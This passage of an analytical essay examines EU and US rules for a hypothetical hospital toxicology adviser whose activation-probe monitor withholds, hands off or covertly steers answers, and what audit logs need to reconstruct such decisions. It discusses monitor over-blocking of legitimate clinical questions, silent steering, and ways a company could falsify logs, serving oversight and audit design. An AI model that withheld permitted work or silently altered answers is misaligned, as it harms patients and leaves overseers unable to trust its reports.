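The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* explains that regulators consider both how much the information matters to the decision and how ill the patient is. Software that advises on overdoses would probably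 be in class IIb or III. Software in any class above I needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale.

The company can't exclude the monitor from that assessment by calling it a separate module. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, points out that the rules also cover standalone software that drives or influences a device. A monitor that withholds the adviser's answer or swaps its model clearly does this, so the notified body should assess the adviser with the monitor switched on.

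These rules are harder to meet if the company rents the model from an AI developer and the monitor comes with it. The company remains responsible for the whole device. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, requires it to state what it needs from a component it buys in and to check that component's known faults. It can hardly do this for the monitor if the supplier may change the threshold at any time.

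### When the safeguard is the hazard

Annex I of the MDR, which applies to every device, requires software to perform repeatably and reliably. A linear probe is repeatable because the same activation always gives the same score. A language model that writes reasons makes its part of the cascade easier to explain, but that part could be harder to certify because the model can give different verdicts on the same question.

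Annex I also requires the manufacturer to control risks in a set order, first designing them out where possible, then adding protective measures such as alarms, then telling users about the risks that remain. A monitor is a protective measure, so ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for devices, requires the manufacturer to check that it works and to look for new risks that it creates. For the adviser, the new risk is that a doctor gets no answer or a poor one.

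Suppose, using invented numbers, that hospital staff ask the adviser 100,000 questions about lethal doses, and one comes from an employee who plans a poisoning. The monitor withholds 5,000 answers, including that one. If one in 1,000 wrongly withheld answers leads to a serious injury, the monitor causes about five serious injuries to prevent at most one poisoning. The result could reverse if 100 of the questions came from would-be poisoners, which is more plausible for a public chat service. A threshold that makes sense for the public may therefore be dangerous in a hospital, even with the same monitor and identically worded questions.

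The harm from a delay depends on the poison. An hour is often too long after cyanide poisoning but usually matters little after a paracetamol overdose, because the antidote acetylcysteine prevents nearly all serious liver damage if treatment starts within about eight hours.

A visible block may be safer than a bad answer that the doctor acts on. Silent steering would be very hard to reconcile with the duty to tell users about remaining risks, so device law permits less secrecy than the AI Act permits for a general chat assistant.

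After release, the manufacturer must keep collecting and analysing data on the device's performance and report serious incidents. The MDR's definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or serious deterioration. By contrast, the AI Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The doctor's handoff could therefore count as a serious incident under the MDR even if a colleague knows the answer and the patient recovers.

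Inadequate information from the manufacturer can be an incident even when the software works as its designers intended. The company might reasonably argue that the software didn't malfunction, since the score of 0.70 lay between the two thresholds. But that doesn't rule out an incident if the instructions never warned the hospital that questions about lethal doses may go to a weaker model.

None of these duties requires anyone to explain the 0.70. The MDR mostly requires evidence of performance from tests, clinical data and follow-up. It also requires records, mainly about the design and complaints, but it has no general duty to log each decision.

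### Whether devices stay under the AI Act

The AI Act supplies that logging duty for high-risk systems, along with human oversight. The vast majority of AI-enabled devices count as high-risk because they need a notified body, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. (IVDs are in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, which have their own regulation.)

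The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced the official guidance on the overlap, MDCG 2025-6, on 19 June 2025. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), the guidance lets a manufacturer add the AI Act's duties to the device's existing quality system and technical file, provided that the file fully meets both laws. The adviser's maker would therefore need a log but could manage it within its existing system.

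On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed changing this by moving both device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, the Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems would then no longer apply to devices directly, but the Commission would have to take them into account when it wrote detailed rules under device law.

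Parliament also wanted the move during negotiations on the AI Act's amendments, but it was rejected in the compromise of 7 May 2026. The amended Act came into force on 27 July with devices still in Section A, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission must now specify by 2 August 2027 which duplicated duties may be limited. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, it may do so only for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, and only where device law protects people at least as well. Logging falls in that range, but the MDR has no equivalent. The hospital's duties as deployer are in Article 26, which is outside the range.

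The December proposal is still pending, however, because it amends the device regulations and follows its own procedure. Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final law. Devices remain under the AI Act for now, but the reform could remove them before the Act's main duties for devices start in August 2028.

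Opinions differ on how much this would matter. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, argues in *Artificial intelligence* that developers would face the same requirements either way, since legislators would otherwise have transferred them into the MDR. BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), an open letter from groups including doctors, hospitals and consumers, argues that device law was not designed for AI and provides no basis for some safeguards, such as deployers' duties and the protection of fundamental rights. The German Medical Association (2026) also objects that Article 26 would no longer apply.

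Both sides could be right, because Team-NB is talking about manufacturers. Legislators could copy a logging requirement for the adviser into the MDR fairly easily. But the hospital would also have to keep the logs and put trained staff in charge of oversight, and those duties fit awkwardly in a law about what manufacturers may sell.

Other parts of the proposal would reduce the available evidence. Certificates, which now last at most five years, could last indefinitely with periodic reviews. Makers of class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports every two years instead of every year, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. More medical software could also fall into class I, where manufacturers generally certify their own products. That would take it out of the AI Act's high-risk category even if devices stayed in Section A. Gleiss Lutz doubts that the wording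 would move more software into class I, because it could still put software in class IIa merely for its use in "non-serious situations".

### The American test of independent review

American law comes closer to rewarding developers whose software gives reasons for its recommendations. Since 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions has not counted as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides such software into "device" and "non-device" products. Non-device software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

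The FDA's current interpretation is in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from three weeks earlier. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the company developed and validated the algorithm. This is much less than a faithful explanation of an individual score. A company could provide this information for a probe without knowing what any of the probe's weights mean, but the professional must still be able to see the medical grounds for the recommendation.

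Another law firm, Hooper Lundy, reports that the FDA now also tolerates software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Previously, non-device software had to offer a list of recommendations. A doctor who sees only one recommendation has fewer hints that the software left something out.

The toxicology adviser would probably fail the test anyway, and even a perfect explanation might not exempt it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the 2026 guidance, software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, because the professional has no time for it. The FDA did not define "time-critical", but an overdose seems a clear example. National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

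The test is poorly suited to blocked answers because it concerns recommendations, and when the monitor withholds the answer, the doctor has no recommendation to review. A weakened answer is worse because the doctor might check every source the adviser cites and find them all sound, without learning that the monitor had withheld the most relevant one. An adviser that silently altered its answers would therefore have a weak claim to the exemption, even if the text it showed was well argued.

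It is also unclear whether seeing the basis of a recommendation protects patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps that showed what the model had relied on reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, an improvement that could be due to chance. Clinicians still followed the advice even though some of the maps highlighted plainly irrelevant features.

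Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA asks for evidence that it is safe and effective. The agency has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, many of which classify images without giving reasons. In the United States, then, a company that can't get an exemption by explaining its software's output has to supply performance data.

### Labels, principles and audit trails

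Several other American documents bear on the adviser once it is a device:

| Document | Status | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI-enabled device software functions | Published as a draft in January 2025 | Evidence of performance |
| Guidance on predetermined change control plans | Final; reissued in August 2025 | Evidence of performance before each planned change |
| Transparency principles for machine learning devices | Non-binding; June 2024 | Performance and limits, with reasons where they exist |
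| 21 CFR Part 11 | Binding since 1997, with relaxed enforcement of some parts since 2003 | Records |

The draft guidance on AI-enabled functions lists what a company should submit before sale, including the training and test data, performance in relevant groups of patients, how people will use the output, and how the company will watch for declines in performance after sale. An application for the adviser that reported only how well the main model answers would be misleading, because some doctors will never receive that model's answer. The company should test the combined system and report wrong handoffs separately.

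The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published the transparency principles, which recommend that companies communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. That qualifier, like "where applicable" in the AI Act's rule on instructions, allows for lawful devices whose logic no one can state. The principles also recommend giving people information when they need it. For the doctor, that means a notice at the moment of the handoff, because a sentence in the manual will not help during an emergency.

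Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations is the rule that explicitly requires audit trails. The trails must be secure, computer-generated and time-stamped, and must record when an operator creates, changes or deletes an electronic record, without hiding earlier entries. But Part 11 covers records that the FDA's other rules require, such as a manufacturer's test results and complaint files, so it doesn't require the adviser to log a score for each question.

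Suppose an engineer lowers the adviser's upper threshold from 0.90 to 0.65 and enters the new value in the design file. An audit trail of the kind Part 11 describes would keep the old value and the date and time of the change. An inspector could tell from it that the doctor's question would have gone to a reviewer in May but been blocked in June. The trail would not show which questions were actually blocked. The FDA announced in 2003 that it would not normally enforce the audit trail requirement by itself, though the underlying duties to keep records remained.

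### Updating the model beneath the monitor

A manufacturer that changes a device significantly normally needs new approval. In 2022, the US Congress allowed companies to have some changes approved in advance. To do this, a company submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan and a later change passes the tests in it, the company can release the change without another application.

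For the adviser, the dangerous change might be one that nobody thinks of as a change to the monitor, such as the company fine-tuning the main model to improve its answers about drugs. The probe's weights stay the same, but the activations shift, and Duan's results show that an unchanged probe can then lose much of its accuracy. A plan limited to changes in the probe's weights would not cover this.

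Under a sensible plan, the company would treat the model, probe, thresholds and reviewer as one unit. Before each update, it would test the new combination on a fixed set of clinicians' questions and a set of planted misuse attempts. The plan would state the limits in advance, such as wrongly withholding or downgrading no more than 1% of clinical questions.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor wrongly intervenes on less than 1% of clinical questions, the company needs to test 299 independent questions with no wrong intervention, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. With one wrong intervention, it needs 473. A manufacturer with a few partner hospitals could collect this many. The company should also keep some questions hidden from its engineers, because if they tune each version on the same 299, they will eventually produce a monitor that handles those questions correctly but few others.

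The protocol must also state what happens after a failure. The company could keep the old model, or repair the probe and repeat the tests. It should not release the new model and promise to repair the monitor later. Hospitals would need to know the version and any change in the system's behavior, particularly if questions it used to answer will now be sent elsewhere.

The FDA expects the changes in such a plan to be specific enough to test. Routine fine-tuning on new drug data might qualify, but replacing the model with a new generation probably wouldn't, because nobody can foresee how the new one will behave. A company that rents its model would also need a contract that lets it stay on the approved version. If the supplier retires that version with two months' notice, the company can't carry out the plan as written.

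The AI Act takes a similar approach. Under the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the provider had not planned it in the initial assessment and it also affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Both regimes depend on tests agreed beforehand, and neither requires the company to explain why the new probe scores a question differently.

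### How deferral has worked in clinics

The best evidence on medical systems that defer comes from breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every scan, so software can take over some of the reading.

*Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening* (Leibig and colleagues, 2022) describes a test on German scans in which software decided the 63% on which it was confident and deferred the other 37% to a radiologist. Together they found 89.8% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the radiologist alone and the 84.6% the software would have found if it had decided every scan.

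In *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained a separate program to choose between the software's reading and the clinicians'. They report that it cut false alarms by a quarter on British scans without missing more cancers. The same method helped with three of five commercial tuberculosis products.

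Both studies simulated deferral on stored scans that radiologists had read as part of a normal day, when most scans were easy. A radiologist who receives only the hard third may tire sooner or come to expect cancer in every scan, and a simulation can't capture either effect.

Two newer studies followed real screening. *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) compared German women whose radiologists used the software with women whose radiologists did not. The software marked more than half of the scans as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to pass a scan it had rated suspicious. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so some of the difference between the groups may come from that choice.

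The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random. Its software gave each scan a risk score. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest score, and one read the rest. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| Study | Design | Effect on workload | Without the software | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | Simulation | Software decided 63% of scans | 87.2% of cancers found | 89.8% of cancers found |
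| Dvijotham and colleagues | Simulation | 66% less work for clinicians | Baseline | 25% fewer false alarms |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Observation of 463,094 women | Radiologists remained responsible for every scan | 5.7 cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 per 1,000 |
| MASAI | Randomised trial, about 106,000 women | 44% fewer readings | 5.0 cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 per 1,000 |

MASAI also measured the harm from missed deferrals. If the software wrongly sends a scan to a single radiologist who then misses a tumour, doctors may find the cancer before the next screening. They found 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be chance, but the trial established that using fewer radiologist readings with the software was not materially worse.

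All four systems deferred based on the software's output scores, and none used an activation monitor. Some medical research does use activations. González and colleagues (2022) detected lung scans unlike the training data by measuring how far the model's activations on them were from its activations on familiar scans. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2025), Strong, Men and Noble describe a language model they built that reads medical reports and defers uncertain ones to people, partly by using a classifier on its internal states. Both studies tested methods and don't show what happens to patients.

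The screening results support deferral, but they don't transfer easily to the toxicology adviser. The screening software defers when its assessment of the patient is uncertain, whereas the adviser's monitor defers when it flags the doctor as suspicious. A deferred scan goes to someone at least as competent as the software, but the doctor's question went to a weaker model. A scan can also wait until the next day, so none of these studies had to measure the minutes lost to deferral.

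A trial of the adviser would have to count them. Investigators could run the adviser with the monitor on and off, then compare the time from a doctor's question to a usable answer and the share of answers with a dangerous error. They would not need to read any activations. Toxicologists could judge the answers without knowing whether the monitor was on, and the questions could come from past cases so that no patient would be at risk.

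## What an audit trail must contain for a decision to be reconstructed

An audit trail is the stored record from which someone else can check what a system decided. To count the minutes that doctors lose to wrong handoffs, investigators need to know when the monitor acted, on which question, and what the doctor received. An auditor looking into a single complaint needs those facts and more, so the trail must record what came in, which components ran, what they computed, what the system did, whom it told, and what happened next.

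### The fields and what each one is for

| Stage | Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| What came in | Every token the model read, including earlier messages, files, search results and the operator's hidden instructions | Did the user's own words trigger the monitor? |
| Which components ran | Versions of the model, monitor and reviewer, with the software, hardware and number format | Did anyone test this monitor on this model? |
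| | Layer, token positions and the rule for combining token scores | Which part of the text produced the score? |
| What they computed | Score for each token and for the whole request, before rounding | How close was the case to a threshold? |
| | Thresholds and their calibration report | Did the system follow its settings, and how often do those settings go wrong? |
| | Reviewer's instructions, verdict and reasons, and whether it saw the score | Did the reviewer judge the question or follow the flag? |
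| What the system did | The action, what triggered it, which model answered, and the answer | What did the user receive, and why? |
| | Steering vector and strength, and the layer and tokens where the system applied them | Did the system alter the model, and did that change the answer? |
| Whom it told | Text and time of the notice | Could the user have known? |
| What happened next | Complaints and overrides, with names and times | Did anyone correct a mistake, and soon enough? |

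An audit trail needs a separate entry for what triggered an intervention, because a system can intervene without a new score. For example, operators of the *Undercurrent* library can make a request fail when the probe runs out of time. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, once Claude has handed a conversation to a fallback model, Anthropic's servers can send later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour. To find out why the tenth message got a weaker answer, a developer may therefore have to look at a decision about the third message.

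Steering needs the most detail. In the hospital example, a log that held only the altered activation, x' = (0.35, −0.65, 0.8), gave a score of 0.45. If the log also holds the vector v = (−1.1, −0.5, −0.8) and the strength α = 0.5, an auditor can undo the change:

x = x' − αv = (0.9, −0.4, 1.2)

This gives the original score of 0.70. The auditor can then run the model with and without the vector and compare the answers. Recording only the steering strength would not be enough, because nobody could tell which direction the system had pushed the model. The record should also state the condition that switched the steering on, because a company could aim steering at particular people, as Forethought warns.

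### The complete record for the overdose question

Suppose the hospital has an organisation account for the assistant, which makes the hospital the deployer. The record of the doctor's question could then look like this. The case and the entries are invented, and the last four columns suggest one way to divide access, which the law does not prescribe. "On demand" means the regulator can order the company to hand over the entry but does not receive it routinely.

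| Field | Entry | Doctor | Hospital | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No. 4471, 4 May 2026, 02:14:07 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question | The doctor's words, 12 tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | On demand |
| Rest of the input | Operator's instructions, 380 tokens; no files or earlier messages | No | No | Yes | On demand |
| Main model | Model A, build 7, 16-bit numbers | Name | Name | Yes | On demand |
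| Monitor | Probe 12, layer 20, average over all 392 tokens | No | No | Yes | On demand |
| Score | Logit 0.85, score 0.70 | On request | No | Yes | On demand |
| Limits | 0.30 and 0.90 | No | No | Yes | On demand |
| Calibration | Report of 2 March 2026, for build 7 | Error rates | Error rates | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer | Model R, build 3; score hidden; verdict "harmful"; reason "lethal quantity, no clinical setting" | No | Reason | Yes | On demand |
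| Action | Handoff to Model B because of the verdict; answer stored | Yes | Yes | Yes | On demand |
| Steering | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice | "Model B answered this question. Category: biology", 02:14:10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Override | Complaint at 02:16; moderator restored Model A at 03:40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hospital sees the reviewer's reason but the doctor does not, because a reason can help a dishonest user and the company has verified only the hospital's identity. The hospital can share the reason with its staff.

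An auditor can confirm from this table alone that the logit of 0.85 gives a score of 0.70, that the system was right to call the reviewer because this score lies between the limits, and that the calibration report covers the build that ran. The auditor can't tell from the table whether the doctor's question produced a logit of 0.85. Checking that requires a replay, which means running the recorded input through the recorded model and monitor again.

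### Rules that a record cannot decide

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe what a record needs when the system is an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as email or databases. Their auditor asks what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. When the auditor checks a rule against the record, the result is that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. They prove that the record is insufficient whenever the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, however many events the operator has logged.

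The operator in the hospital case might have five rules:

| Rule | Fields it depends on |
|---|---|
| A score between the limits goes to the reviewer before any handoff | Score, limits, verdict, action |
| Every handoff comes with a notice | Action, notice |
| The calibration report covers the model in use | Model version, report |
| The system never steers without telling the user | Steering, notice |
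| Someone settles each complaint within an hour | Times of complaint and override |

An auditor can decide all five rules from the full record. The system complied with the first four and violated the last, because the moderator took 84 minutes. If the operator had not logged notices, two of the five rules would be undecidable, lowering the share of decidable rules from 100% to 60%. Logging another million decisions without notices would not raise that share.

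Under their strict definition, Nian and colleagues would count both rules about notices as undecidable even if the system never handed over or steered anything, in which case it complied with both rules whatever the missing field would have contained. The 60% is therefore better read as a warning about the log's design than as a count of disputes that nobody can settle. Their framework also covers only rules that a machine can check, which excludes the question of whether the doctor's question was harmful.

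A log can fall short in two ways. It can record every intervention but omit almost all the fields needed to reconstruct one, as when each entry says only "flagged". It can also describe each event well but leave out how the events connect. If the doctor's first attempt was blocked and a reworded one went through, an auditor who sees only the second attempt will misjudge the case. An empty field is also ambiguous, because it can mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it, so the hospital's record has "None" under steering instead of a blank.

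Keeping such records need not slow a system much. Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls and writes signed records of them, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But all of Nian and colleagues' evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and they have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish. Aegis also records tool calls rather than a monitor's scores, so the delay from recording scores could be different.

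Entries missing from an audit trail are hard to recover later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that plants a statistical pattern in each agent's text as the agent writes. An auditor with the key to the pattern could identify with 82% to 87% accuracy which agent wrote a given token, even without logs. But the operator has to plant the pattern in advance, and an auditor still could not recover an unrecorded monitor threshold from the text.

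### What users receive today

Developers who use Claude through its API get a small part of this record. Anthropic returns a refusal as a normal response with two main fields. The category names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and the explanation is a sentence for people to read. Anthropic's example explanation, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", adds nothing to the category. Both fields are empty if the refusal fits none of the named categories. The wording of explanations can change, so Anthropic advises developers to display the text and not to process it automatically, and an auditor can't reliably count reasons by searching for phrases.

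If a fallback model answers, the response names both models and the category that triggered the handoff, and lists every attempt with its token counts. The documented fields do not include a score, a threshold, a monitor version, a calibration report, a reviewer's verdict or any record of steering. A developer could check compliance with only two of the hospital's five rules: the one about handoff notices and, by keeping a diary of complaints, the one about the deadline.

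The response can also omit text the first model had already written. If a classifier stops Claude halfway through an answer and the developer is not streaming the output, Anthropic returns only the fallback model's answer. The billing record includes the number of discarded tokens but not their content, so the developer would have no evidence that the discarded text was harmless.

Even a professional evaluator's logs can lack fields. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* says that its testing software, Inspect, records which model was requested, which one answered, and how often these handoffs happened in each test. It also says that the API does not report the category when a fallback model answers, although Anthropic's guide shows the category in the response. One of the two pages is probably out of date. Anyone who relied on *Fallbacks* would be unable to break down handoffs by category.

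By default, Inspect typically scores a refused test as zero, and UK AISI warns that this looks the same as a genuine failure. A company could then conclude that a model lacks knowledge of toxicology when a monitor had stopped it from answering.

### Why a replay gives slightly different numbers

A probe is a fixed formula, so it might seem that the same question must always give the same score. The formula is exact, but the activation it reads can change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers after each step, and the result depends on the order of the steps. The 16-bit format bf16, which many language models use, keeps only eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. If a computer rounds to bf16 after every addition, then

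(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

The order in which a server adds numbers often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. The batch size varies with how many other people are using the service, so someone who replays the doctor's question at noon may get a slightly different activation from the one the server computed at two in the morning.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews, then ran them with different batch sizes and number formats. In bf16, changing the batch size moved the activations of the two larger models by about 1%. In fp16, the other 16-bit format, which keeps three more binary digits of precision, the shift was about an eighth as large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism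 in LLM Inference* (2025) found a similar gap in models' token probabilities, which usually varied five to eight times as much in bf16 as in fp16.

The table shows how often a probe's verdict on the same example changed between two runs.

| What differed between the runs | Probe reads the prompt | Probe reads the 20th token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 32-bit numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, fp16 | 0.018% | 0.63% |
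| Batch size, bf16 | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| 32-bit numbers in one run, bf16 in the other | 0.117% | 4.37% |

For a probe that reads only the user's prompt, a replay in bf16 would reverse about one verdict in 700. Reversals are much more common when the probe reads the model's answer, because a tiny numerical shift can change which word the model picks and therefore the text that follows. When the batch size changed in bf16, a quarter of the answers differed at the 20th token. Across all comparisons, the probe's verdict at that token changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and in 0.15% of cases where it had not.

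An auditor can avoid most of this trouble by feeding the recorded answer back into the model instead of letting the model write a new one, which is a good reason to store the answer's exact tokens. Khatri also warns against judging a monitor's stability by its accuracy, since new mistakes and corrected ones largely cancel out. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points while 2.76% of verdicts changed.

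Khatri's tasks were easy, and the batches were small compared with a commercial service's. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive because they have to separate harder cases at very low false alarm rates. In one of Sinha's early tests of attacked agents, moving the calculation to a different type of processor changed the result for two of 60 cases, both borderline.

### When the difference could reverse a decision

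The hospital's probe is simple enough to work out the largest possible effect. If rounding adds a small error δ to the activation, the logit changes by w·δ, which can be no larger than the length of w times the length of δ. Here w has length 1.449 and the activation has length 1.552, so an error of 1% has length 0.0155:

|w·δ| ≤ 1.449 × 0.0155 ≈ 0.0225

The logit for the doctor's question could therefore fall anywhere between about 0.828 and 0.873, which corresponds to scores from 0.696 to 0.705. All of these scores are well between 0.30 and 0.90, so the replay would confirm that the question belonged with the reviewer.

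If the original score had been 0.899, the system would have sent the question to the reviewer, but a replay could give 0.901, at which the system blocks. Since neither score is the true one, an auditor should report that the case lay within rounding error of the limit. In practice, the difference between runs is likely to be smaller than this worst case, because the errors in thousands of numbers seldom all push the score the same way.

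Auditors need to know how much a model's results normally vary before they can call a mismatch suspicious. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure this variation by running the approved model on several acceptable combinations of hardware and software, and flag a provider only if its results fall outside that range. They cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with settings meant to remove all randomness, produced 80 different answers. An auditor who required identical text would therefore accuse many honest providers.

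DiFR can also compare activations without storing them in full. The company multiplies the activation a by a random matrix P that the auditor can regenerate, and keeps only the short result, f = Pa, as a fingerprint. In a replay, the auditor computes a fingerprint of the new activation with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two. With two tokens of output, this almost perfectly distinguished the approved model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers. It should also expose strong steering, if the company takes the fingerprint after applying the vector. In the hospital example, steering moves the activation by 47% of its length, while rounding moves it by 1%.

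But a fingerprint can't show where the text came from. A dishonest company could invent a question, run it through the approved model and store the matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues write that matching activations prove that someone can reconstruct the calculation, not that the model generated the text in the normal way.

### Changed software, retired models and missing context

Batch size is not the only thing that can change. *TOPLOC* (2025) also lists the GPU model, its software version, how the attention layers are programmed, and how work is divided among processors. Outsiders can't control any of these. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that when researchers sent OpenAI's API thousands of requests with fixed random seeds, the answers still diverged at a small number of tokens.

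Engineers can remove much of this variation with programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and so give identical results on fixed hardware. A company that used them for its live service could replay decisions exactly for as long as it kept the same machines. If it used them only for the audit, the audit would be repeatable, but its result could still differ slightly from the original score.

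A retired model is a bigger obstacle to reconstructing a decision, although storing the model is cheap. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, and the linear probe that reads all its layers takes up less than one megabyte. Keeping machines and software that can still run the model years later is expensive. If the company has deleted the model but kept the doctor's activation, an auditor can still recompute w·x + b and get 0.70. That would confirm the probe's arithmetic but not that the activation came from the doctor's question.

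Missing context is harder to notice, because the replay runs without error and returns another score. Sinha therefore labels each stored activation by its origin. An "exact prefix" activation comes from the exact text the model had read when it made the decision. A "normalized replay" activation comes from a prompt rebuilt from stored fields, such as the user's task and the contents of an email. Each record also contains a hash of the prompt, which changes if any character of the prompt changes.

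In Sinha's early runs, the rebuilt prompts accidentally included the agent's proposed action and whether an attack was present, which gave the monitors part of the answer. Sinha found the leak through the stored details and removed it. In a later test with 200 records, a probe separated attacked from clean cases almost perfectly with both exact prompts (AUROC 1.000) and rebuilt ones (0.999).

That result gives more assurance about the ranking of cases than about any individual score. Suppose the operator had told the model, in hidden instructions, that its users work in a hospital. An auditor who rebuilt the prompt from the doctor's chat history would leave that sentence out and might get 0.78 instead of 0.70. Both scores would still rank above most harmless questions, but the difference is many times larger than rounding can explain. The auditor could use the hash to detect that the two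 prompts differed.

### Logs that reveal later changes

An auditor also has to be sure that nobody edited the record after the complaint arrived. One common method is a hash chain. For each new entry eₙ, the software computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone later changes the doctor's score in entry 4471 from 0.70 to 0.95, the stored hash h₄₄₇₁ no longer matches the entry. Correcting that hash makes the next one wrong, so they would have to correct every later hash in the log too.

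A company that controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the last entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. To make such changes detectable, it can give the latest hash to an outsider every night. An altered log would then not match the hash the outsider holds. The company could still change a day's entries undetected before that night's handover.

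Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels: none, logs to which software can only add entries, hash chains, and digital signatures that outsiders can check without relying on the original system. They also point out that a company can't protect a log retroactively. If it signs an unprotected log in June, the signature reveals later changes but not earlier ones. A company that holds the signing key could also rewrite a log it signed early and sign the new version, so an outsider's copy of the hash remains useful.

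None of this ensures that an entry was correct when it was written. If the software recorded 0.95 when the probe had computed 0.70, whether through a fault or by design, the chain will preserve 0.95. It will also show no gap if the software never logged a steered answer. The audit trails that 21 CFR Part 11 requires for some medical records have the same weakness, since they preserve old entries without checking them for accuracy.

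Checking whether a log entry is true requires evidence from outside the log. A replay can expose a false score, and the doctor's own copy of the answer and notice can expose a false account of what the system did. If the company wants to keep its monitor secret, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the replay, though it would take much more computation.

### What it costs to keep the record

Text takes far less storage than activations. The text of a 1,000-token request takes about 4 kilobytes, and so do its 1,000 token scores. The open model Llama 3 8B computes 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, the activations for the same request take about 8 megabytes for one layer and 262 megabytes for all of them. If a probe escalates 55,000 of a million requests, the rate in Anthropic's trial, saving all their activations from a model of this size would take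 about 14 terabytes, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for the text. Fingerprints like those used in DiFR need only a few bytes per token.

Storing activations instead of words would not better protect the doctor's privacy, because the words can be recovered from the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for practically any weights a standard language model could have, two different texts give different activations at their last token. It also presents a method for recovering the text from one layer's activations at every position. Starting with the first position, the method tries possible tokens until one produces the stored activation, then moves to the next position. This requires the model's weights, which the company has and a well-equipped auditor might have.

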